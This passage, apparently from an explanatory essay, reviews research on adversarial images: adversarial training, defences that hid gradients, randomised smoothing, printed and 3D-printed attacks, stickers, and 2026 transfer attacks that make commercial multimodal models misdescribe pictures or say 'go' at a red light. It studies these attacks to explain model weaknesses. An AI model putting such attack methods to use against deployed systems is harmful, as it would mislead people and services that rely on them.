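This is more than *a*, so the score changes sign. The same argument works in the other direction for a negative score. This argument follows the gradient continuously, but the full proof shows that a single step is enough.

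Fact 3 means the network is nearly linear close to the picture, so the linear explanation works well for random networks, but it may not work for trained ones. In the trained networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured, the gradient changed by more than 250% on average, far more than fact 3 allows. Training also pushes scores away from zero, so fact 1 may fail as well. Ilyas and colleagues trained a network that kept 70.9% accuracy under attack, so training can remove some of the weakness. The theorem therefore doesn't show why trained networks fail.

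A network with random weights doesn't recognise anything and its labels are arbitrary, yet a tiny change to an image can flip them. So being easy to fool doesn't by itself show that a network has learned the wrong patterns.

### Artefacts that help with prediction

The experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of the faint patterns are more than noise. These patterns may be real features of cats and dogs, but the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that some may instead be artefacts, which are by-products of the way an instrument processes its input. Lens flare, for example, reliably indicates where a bright light is, so a program could use it to predict light sources, even though the scene itself contains no flare.

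Buckner experienced a similar case when he lived in Germany. Flickering sunlight in one forest on his cycling route regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras anywhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest. The layers of a network might likewise turn ordinary photographs into internal signals that predict the label but don't correspond to anything in the scene.

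Buckner was just as wary of dismissing the patterns only because people can't see them. Some birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell, so they may see striking markings on plumage that looks dull to people. Those markings are real, and the patterns a network detects may be too.

He suggested three ways to tell real features from artefacts. Researchers could trace each kind of pattern to the design choices that produce it, check whether very different methods find the same pattern, and test whether acting on a pattern has the effects one would expect if it were real. Transfer between network designs is weak evidence of the second kind, because the networks usually learn from similar photographs by similar methods.

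Buckner also suggested that the patterns that make networks vulnerable may be the ones that let them outperform people. His example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. He speculated that this success might depend on complex patterns spread across the whole protein that people can't grasp. If something similar is true of images, relying on patterns people can't see could be part of what makes a network superhuman. But Buckner did not show whether any particular pattern in an image classifier is an artefact or a real feature.

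His argument is compatible with the premise that networks track something else, but it makes that premise less damaging. A program that finds lamps by their flare is tracking something other than the lamp, but the lamp causes the flare.

### Which explanations support the premise

The strongest support for the premise comes from Ilyas and colleagues and from the version of boundary tilting in which the tilt improves accuracy. In both, an attack changes something that the network also uses to label ordinary photographs correctly. Tilts that do not improve accuracy, Nakkiran's perturbations, errors in noise and the theorem about random networks all weaken the premise, because in each case an attack could succeed even against a network that labels ordinary photographs by the object. The linear explanation is compatible with either view.

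Several of these explanations may be true at once, even of the same network, so one adversarial image is not enough to show what a network relies on. Critics need further evidence, such as a new network learning correct labels from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues showed this for CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which gives critics good reason to say that ordinary classifiers use some patterns people can't see. They have much less reason to say that classifiers use only those patterns. The resistant network, which has to do without most of the faint patterns, still labelled 90.8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so ordinary networks can learn the more robust patterns too.

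## Whether training can remove the weakness

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues proposed countering adversarial images by generating them during training and teaching the network their correct labels. Researchers still train the most resistant networks this way. The method removes much of the weakness but far from all of it.

### An inner search and an outer update

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as

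min E[ max L(θ, x + r, y) ],

where the minimum is over the weights θ and the maximum is over all perturbations r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the most damaging perturbation for the current network. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, finding weights that keep the loss low even after that perturbation. If ε is zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

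In practice, the trainer alternates between the two:

1. Take a small batch of training pictures.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run several steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a high-loss version of each picture within the budget.
3. Hold the altered pictures fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.
4. Take the next batch and run a fresh attack, because the weights have changed.

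It isn't obvious that step 3 works, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial images fall steadily during training.

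The inner search has to be strong. A network trained using the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large budget learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that this method produces but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large, because it must give the right label throughout a small region around each picture. Some small networks that learned well from ordinary pictures gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD.

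On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, their best network labelled 56.1% of test images correctly after a one-step gradient attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Images made to fool an ordinary network hardly affected it, and it still labelled about 86% of them correctly.

### What it costs

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 researchers commonly use ten attack steps per batch, so each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Resistant networks also need more weights and more training pictures. Training the best network in that study to sort tiny pictures into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training Llama 7B, a language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10²².

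Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.3% on them, while the same design with ordinary training scored 95.2%. Part of the loss may arise because a resistant network has to ignore the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, which help to predict labels. Later networks have recovered most of the difference, and the 2024 network scored 93.68%.

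A small loss of accuracy matters for the superhuman claim because the networks' lead is narrow. Greedy Soups beat Labeller E by 1.2 percentage points on ImageNet photographs, so a hardened version that lost two points would fall behind.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers have looked for defences that need less computation. Defensive distillation had seemed to work only because it made the gradient too small for attackers to use, and other defences turned out to have a similar fault. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine methods from a leading machine-learning conference that year, nearly all of them defences that their inventors claimed would withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the adversarial images still existed but the gradient no longer led to them. New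 attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the network's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The defence's inventors had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. The new attack cut that to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

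Another defence resized each picture by a random amount and added a random border, so the gradient for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over many random choices cut accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to zero, though the defence's inventors had thought it computationally impossible to attack many choices together. A third, PixelDefend, first cleaned the picture with a long computation whose gradient was too unstable to use. Approximating that gradient cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%.

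Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should make a tester suspect the attack instead of trusting the defence:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial images where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- An attack with no limit on the changes still fails on some pictures.

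The last can't be a sign of real resistance, because an attacker with no limit could turn every picture into the same grey square.

They also advised anyone who proposes a defence to make a claim that others can test, such as "90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access". The defender should then attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works, since real attackers will adapt to it. A defence that only slows an attack from one second per picture to ten shouldn't count as more resistant. Even a careful test can't prove resistance, though, because a better attack may exist.

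### Randomised smoothing

A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives the exact guarantee for a method that turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label a picture, g makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs f on all of them and gives the label f chose most often. The noise added to each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

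Suppose f gives the label "cat" to a share p₁ of all possible noisy copies, and the next most common label gets a share p₂. Then g will answer "cat" for every picture whose L2 distance from the original is less than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. With only two labels this simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). If f answers "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies and σ is 0.25, then R is 2.33 × 0.25, or about 0.58.

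The guarantee works because an attacker who changes the picture by r also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can change only slightly. In the worst case for g, the boundary is flat and at right angles to r, and the share of "cat" votes falls to Φ(2.33 − ‖r‖/σ), which reaches one half when ‖r‖ is 2.33σ. The network f may misclassify images much closer to the picture than that, but too few of the noisy copies are misclassified to change the majority vote that g returns.

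Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a high probability, which the user sets. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the user can only be 99.9% sure that p₁ is at least 99.3%. With two labels, that bound gives a radius of 2.46σ.

The guarantee is that the label stays the same, which is no help if the label was wrong to begin with. Certified accuracy therefore counts only pictures that g labels correctly and whose label provably can't change within the radius. Cohen and colleagues gave these approximate figures for ImageNet:

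| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but destroys more of the picture, so accuracy on ordinary pictures falls. The radii are also small. Shifting all 150,528 numbers by one brightness level makes an L2 change of about 1.5, and shifting them by four levels makes a change of about 6.1. None of these certificates covers the four-level shift, although that size, 4/255, is a standard limit for testing ImageNet networks. The figures date from 2019, when smoothing was the only method that could certify networks on full-size ImageNet pictures.

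### Scores on current benchmarks

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks hardened networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares some of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 networks with an ordinary one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ImageNet networks on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs. The table shows some of these results beside the earlier ones. Every network in it was tested with AutoAttack except the 2017 network, which was tested with 20 steps of PGD.

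| Network | Dataset and L∞ budget | Ordinary pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training, 2017 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ResNet-101, adversarial training | ImageNet, 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarial training | ImageNet, 4/255 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
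| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial training | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin-L, the strongest ImageNet network in the table, still mislabels under attack about 22% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. Seventeen other networks from the February 2025 leaderboard scored between 38.8% and 61.4% on the same sample. The sample has only 1,000 photographs, so each score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the order of the best few networks is uncertain. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores aren't comparable because both the budget and the number of classes differ.

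Progress since 2017 has been real, but Salvatore and colleagues still judge networks to be "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

### Whether more computing power would be enough

CIFAR-10 is a simple dataset, and Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why resistance on it was still so far from complete. To find out whether scale was the problem, they trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures. They then fitted formulas such as

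loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Two of the three versions they tried also took account of how realistic the artificial pictures were.

The fits suggested that the previous best networks were too large for how much they had been trained. By balancing size and training better and using more computing power, the team raised the best adversarial accuracy from about 71% to 73.71%.

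But the formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic pictures. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. This is a very long extrapolation, since the paper's best network had used a little more than 10²¹ operations. The estimate also assumes that training methods don't improve.

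The estimated human score, 90.46%, is close to the predicted limit of about 90%. The invalid pictures, which no longer show their original class, may explain both figures. The match might also be a coincidence, because the extrapolation is long and there were few raters. GPT-4, which rated the same pictures, correctly identified only 44% of those that had fooled the network.

Invalid pictures make a perfect score impossible, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people. The estimated human lead is 16.8 points on all the altered pictures (90.46% to 73.71%) and 17.0 points without the invalid ones (96.46% to 79.49%). Both human figures rest on the assumption that people would get right every picture the network got right.

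These results bear on a 2018 disagreement that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, expected networks to keep "weird squiggles" in what they learn, and thought that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough data and a large enough network. Bartoldson and colleagues' curve rises towards the estimated human level, as Christiano expected, but reaching that level would take more computing power than anyone could supply, which fits Yudkowsky's view.

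The post tentatively favoured Christiano's view, because Gaziv and colleagues had found that images made with resistant networks also change what people report seeing. A commenter disagreed, arguing that adversarial training makes a network rely less on particular features without fixing the underlying weakness. Two experiments from 2026 help decide between these views by testing resistant networks on pictures well outside the budget used in training.

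### Static that resistant networks still label

Salvatore and colleagues started with pictures of random static and followed the gradient until a network assigned each one to a class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. The maximum for a CIFAR-10 picture is 3,072. Real photographs of one class vary substantially in only about 10 directions, but the pictures that an ordinary network classified this confidently varied in about 3,060.

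The figure was about 250 for the most resistant networks, and nearly all of their pictures still looked like noise. A few pictures from a network with 71.07% adversarial accuracy looked like horses, dogs or deer. The 90% threshold makes the noise more striking, because resistant networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to real photographs they label correctly.

Across 18 networks, those with higher adversarial accuracy tended to accept pictures that varied in fewer directions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial images exist because the pictures a network calls "cat" spread in almost every direction, so some of them must lie close to any photograph of a dog. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, since adversarial training might change both measures separately. The experiment does show that training these networks against small perturbations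 still left them vulnerable to fooling images.

### Pictures that divide resistant networks

Static is arguably an unfair test because it belongs to none of a network's classes, so Reznik and colleagues used pictures with object-like forms. They formed six pairs from the four hardened ImageNet networks in the table above. For each pair, they searched for pictures that one network confidently labelled "lion", for example, and the other confidently labelled "race car".

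The search adjusted 130 input numbers of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, instead of pixels. Its algorithm tried a group of candidates and moved towards those that divided the networks most. It used no gradients, so hiding the gradients couldn't disrupt it. With eight classes, there were 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of networks. The team kept the three most divisive pictures for each, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures.

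Sixty people took part online, after quality checks excluded four others. Each person saw 168 of the pictures with no time limit, chose between the two labels and rated the choice as certain, hesitating or a guess. Ten people judged each picture. The table shows how well different predictors matched an individual's choices.

| Predictor | Match with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on pictures made to divide them from another | 48.6–51.3% |
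| The same four, on pictures made with other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other hardened networks, on all the pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

The chance-level result is easy to misread because the team selected pictures on which the two networks disagreed. With only two labels to choose from, each person had to agree with exactly one of the two. The four networks' scores would therefore have averaged 50% whatever people answered.

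The method left open how that agreement would be divided among the networks. If one network had classified the pictures as people do, its score would have been high and the others' would have fallen. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating people whose choices followed one network's probabilities and varied as much as the real participants' did. That network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With the real participants, no network came close, even on pictures where all ten people agreed (45.3% to 54.5%) or on choices that people rated as certain (48.0% to 52.6%). So none of the four networks was much closer to human judgement than the others, but the 50% figure doesn't estimate how often they generally agree with people.

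When the researchers also accounted for how confident the people and networks were, the two convolutional networks weakly matched people, and the two transformers showed no significant match.

The 17 other networks played no part in making the pictures, so they give a better measure of the gap. On average, they agreed with an individual on 67.3% of the pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. This gap of 14 points may still be larger than it would be on pictures chosen at random, because the team picked pictures that divided networks with similar training and did not look for ones that divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have peculiarities that nobody can target in the same way.

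The results are consistent with the networks' adversarial accuracy, which covers only changes of up to 4/255 to real photographs. Adversarial training doesn't directly teach a network where to draw the line between "lion" and "race car" in pictures far from any photograph. The results do weaken the optimistic reading of Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, because a resistant network can share enough with human vision to make images that change people's answers and still sort unfamiliar pictures differently from people. The most resistant of the 17 networks didn't agree with people more than the others did, although a modest trend could go undetected in so few networks.

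## Whether adversarial images matter in real use

The intended-task reply holds only if adversarial images don't turn up in the jobs people give to image recognisers. That would be so if the images stopped working when photographed, or if nobody who supplies the pictures had a reason to make them. In most of the attacks described so far, the network received a digital file in which the attacker had set every pixel. A car or security camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker can change only what is in front of the lens.

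### Photographs of printed pictures

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether small perturbations still fool a network when its input comes from a camera. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, under ordinary indoor lighting and from roughly straight on. A program used codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and crop out the pictures, and Inception v3 then classified them.

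The table gives the network's top-1 accuracy when each pixel can change by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255. Each row comes from a different random set of 102 pictures.

| Attack | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterated, aimed at the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

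The simplest attack worked almost as well after its images were printed and photographed. The attack aimed at the least likely label was by far the most effective on the original image files but the least effective on photos of the printouts, with 72% of its successes lost in the process. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterated attacks like this one rely on finer patterns, which printing and photography easily destroy.

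They also tried letting the attacker choose pictures, keeping only those that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence. This helped the one-step attack, and the camera now undid only 5% of its successes. It made the other two attacks less effective, and the camera undid 60% and 88% of theirs. The high confidence had probably depended on exact combinations of pixel values that didn't survive printing.

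In separate tests on image files, changing the brightness and contrast did little to stop the attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression, the usual way to shrink photo files, sometimes made 80% to 90% of the successful iterated attacks fail. A camera therefore offers some protection, but a simple attack still worked without any adjustment, at least when the page was flat and faced the lens.

### Stop signs at two distances

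Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that a moving car is protected from adversarial images because it sees a sign from many distances and angles. They attacked YOLO, a detector that finds and labels each object in a scene instead of giving the whole picture one label. They cropped the stop signs out of 100 photos taken from a car, made three altered versions of each, printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The sheets are much smaller than real signs, so these distances correspond to seeing a real sign from a few metres away.

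| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterated attack more than halved the detection rate at half a metre, but none of the attacks made any real difference at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a small range of distances, and that its controller would make the right decision most of the time.

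The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72% of the ordinary signs, so an attack had fewer correct detections to prevent. The team also printed signs made to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier and showed them to the same detector. One of those attacks got stronger with distance. YOLO detected 47% of its signs at half a metre and only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered ones. These perturbations were coarser, so they showed up better from further away. The test had only 30 signs, so 7% is about two of them, but the result suggests that distance weakens only some patterns.

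The researchers left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. If no one can, they wrote, adversarial images might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

### Optimising over many viewpoints

In the same month, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, described a way to make such patterns. (Anish Athalye went on to co-write the study of obfuscated gradients.) Earlier attacks looked for a change that works on one exact picture. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, looks for a change that works on average over all the views a camera might have. With l for the chosen wrong label and t for a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, the attacker's problem is

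maximise E[ log P(l | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from a chosen range T.

The first term rewards the network's confidence in the wrong label after the transformation. The second penalises the visible difference between the altered and original images under the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The distance d measures this difference on a colour scale where equal steps look about equally large to people.

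Suppose one change to a picture raises the first term by 3 from one viewpoint and lowers it by 1 from two others, while a second change raises it by 1 from all three. An attacker who checks only the first viewpoint will choose the first change, but one who uses EOT will choose the second because its average gain is 1, compared with 0.33 for the first.

For a solid object, the attacker alters the texture, which is the coloured pattern on the surface:

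1. Take a batch of 40 views of the object, with random camera positions, lighting and backgrounds.
2. Draw the object with its current texture in each view. Every pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient can pass back from the picture to the texture.
3. Average the gradients over the 40 views and adjust the texture.
4. Replace at least eight of the views with new ones and repeat.

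For objects they meant to print, the researchers also varied camera noise and the printer's colour errors. All their tests used Inception v3, with full access to its weights.

| Test | Chosen wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 altered pictures, 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated objects, 100 random views each | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, 100 photos | 82% (rifle) | 2% |
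| 3D-printed baseball, 100 photos | 59% (espresso) | 10% |

The network had labelled the unaltered turtle and baseball correctly in every photo. For the altered turtle, the researchers counted any of ImageNet's five turtle classes as correct, and the network still got only 2 photos right. Lu and colleagues had relied on most frames being labelled correctly, but a majority vote over many photos of this turtle would still be wrong.

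EOT generally needs a larger change to the object to cover a wider range of viewpoints. The turtle fooled a classifier that gives one label to the whole picture, whereas the stop-sign tests had used a detector. Three of the four members of the stop-sign team soon fooled two standard detectors, including YOLO, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They also made physical objects that fooled the detectors, though the objects needed large perturbations.

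### Stickers that work on any scene

An attacker who doesn't mind a visible change has an easier job. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced a small area of the picture completely and left the rest alone. They adapted EOT to optimise the patch p:

maximise E[ log P(l | A(p, x, s, t)) ].

Here A is the picture made by applying the transformation t to the patch and pasting it onto the picture x at position s. The average covers many pictures, positions and transformations, so the finished patch doesn't depend on the background. An attacker doesn't need to know anything about the scene, and could post the patch online for other people to print.

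In one demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a photo of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed sticker next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They also optimised some patches on five ImageNet networks together, and others on four of the networks to test on the fifth. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places on 400 randomly chosen test pictures. A patch had to be fairly large to fool a network it hadn't been optimised on, but the optimised patches did far better than a photo of a real toaster pasted in the same way. On a phone app from another company, the sticker worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

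Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the way the task is set up. Because each ImageNet photograph has only one correct label, the network learns to name whatever stands out most. They expected an object detector to label the sticker a toaster and still find the banana. Some of the failure therefore comes from having to give a single label. But a person who also had to give one label, and chose to name the sticker, would be unlikely to call it a toaster.

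### An open model at a red light

Multimodal models answer in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a January 2026 demonstration on one such model, Google's open model PaliGemma 2. It turns a picture into tokens, the units that a language model processes, and handles them together with the tokens of the question. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question was always "should I stop or go?" The model answered "stop" for the unaltered picture.

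The attacker in this demonstration had full access to the model and knew the question. The attack used PGD, with the gap between the logits for "stop" and "go" as the loss. After 4 steps, the logit for "stop" was still higher, at 13.1 to 11.8. After 8 steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 steps it led by 13.7 to 5.6, which makes "go" more than 3,000 times as probable as "stop". The same procedure could make the model answer "eject". A classifier with only the labels "stop" and "go" could not give that answer, so the designers of a system built around a model like the one attacked may not have planned for it.

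NVIDIA also optimised a white square in the picture to imitate a sticker. That patch needed pixel-perfect placement, and NVIDIA thought it unlikely to work as a real sticker unless the attacker added EOT. The camera is less of an obstacle for a program that operates a computer by looking at screenshots, because an advertiser supplies the pixels of a banner ad without printing or photographing anything. NVIDIA's demonstration used a small model and a single scene, so it shows the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

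### Commercial models in 2026

The companies behind the leading multimodal models keep the weights secret, so an attacker has to rely on transfer. The usual method starts with a source picture and a target picture. An encoder, the part of a model that takes in pictures, turns each one into lists of numbers. The attacker alters the source until several freely available encoders give it nearly the same numbers as the target, and hopes that the commercial model's encoder does the same. In one example, the source was a duck and the target was a rusty metal object half under water.

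*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, a preprint by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), covers the newest commercial models in these tests. The team altered 1,000 pictures using five open encoders and a budget of 16/255, and asked each commercial model to describe each altered picture in up to 25 words. GPT-4o then rated from 0 to 1 how similar each description was to that commercial model's description of the target picture. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table also shows an earlier attack, MPCAttack, with the same budget and encoders.

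| Model | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Jia and colleagues tested the new attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. All three models described the wrong scene most of the time, though the attack worked somewhat less often on the first two than on their predecessors, and somewhat more often on the third. Lenient scoring by GPT-4o is unlikely to explain the high success rate, because two older attacks with the same budget succeeded on fewer than 1% of the pictures. The success rate may even understate the errors, since a description can be wrong without matching the target.

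JPEG compression helped less than it had against the iterated attacks used for the printed pictures. On a smaller set of 100 pictures and six commercial models, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%. The best of the six defences the team tried, a program that tries to clean the picture first, cut the rate to 58.7%.

In another preprint, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) used the same budget on 100 pairs of pictures. They covered parts of the source picture, asked an open model about the rest, and concentrated the perturbation where covering the picture changed the answers most. The resulting pictures, built without querying the commercial models, fooled GPT-5 on 93% of pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 64%. Querying the targeted commercial model 121 times per picture raised these rates by four to six percentage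 points.

Extra reasoning before answering made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack still fooled it on 60% of the pictures, which weakens the idea that models would catch these errors if they had a second step after the first impression, as people do.

The headline rates should be read with caution. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set the threshold for success at 0.3. People who checked 300 of the automatic scores agreed with 93.7% of them, but the descriptions often matched the target only loosely. For GPT-5, 88% of descriptions mentioned at least one of three keywords for the target, but only 19% mentioned all three. Results also vary a lot between laboratories. Jia and colleagues found that an earlier attack called FOA fooled Gemini 3.5 Flash on 34% of pictures and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 47%, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy got 84% and 20% for the same attack. The looser threshold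 could explain Gemini's higher figure but not Claude's lower one, so it would be unwise to rank the companies on these numbers.

Other work from 2025 and 2026 fits the same picture:

- *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which has passed peer review at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, claims success rates of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the same attack fooled GPT-5.5 on only 28.5% of pictures.
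- *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models were harder to fool than GPT-4.1 models.
- *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) gives success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.
- In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older attacks never reached a strict similarity threshold of 0.9 on six commercial models. Their average similarity was 0.06 or less, so a looser threshold would hardly have helped them.

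Newer models resist older attacks, but so far, researchers have quickly found others that work on them. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched or announced in September 2026.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call their altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals, but people in the trials described earlier usually noticed changes half as large. People can notice a change without being misled by it, and participants in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues correctly named most pictures with changes of this size.

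### What real attackers do

Adversarial images can fool cameras and current commercial models, but that doesn't show that anyone would bother to use them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service whose attacker would need to make a change that people can't see, and didn't find a compelling example. The team included Ian Goodfellow, who had made the panda image, and Gilmer had worked on the adversarial patch.

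They sorted attackers by what the attackers need from a picture:

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with odd cropping or a film of a television screen.
- A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image has to get the message across, and can design the image from scratch.
- Someone on a list of banned visitors has to get past a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards. Any disguise that looks like a real face will do.
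- A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show it anything at all.

Several of these attacks have happened. Pirates have re-filmed screens and hidden films inside 360-degree videos to get past YouTube's copyright checks, spammers have sent images designed to defeat filters, and hackers have claimed to unlock phones protected by Apple's Face ID. Many of these pictures are not adversarial images in the usual sense, because cropping a film or pointing a camera at a television needs no optimisation.

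Gilmer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the stop sign, a popular example in the field. An attacker who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Either method works reliably in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. They made a similar point about the eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. An intruder who has to get past a guard as well as a camera would do better with a good mask, which fools both.

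They granted that a subtle change gives the attacker better deniability and may go unnoticed for longer. Their search also dates from 2018, and one later use seems to call for subtlety. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) mentions using perturbations to protect large collections of images. The owner presumably wants the pictures to look normal to people but mislead any model that processes them. The amount of computation is still an obstacle at that scale, because every step of the optimisation has to run through several encoders.

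So the reply is right that tiny perturbations are rare in practice, partly because attackers have easier methods. But people still try every day to defeat the recognisers used in spam filters and copyright checks.

### A photo library, a content filter and a driving system

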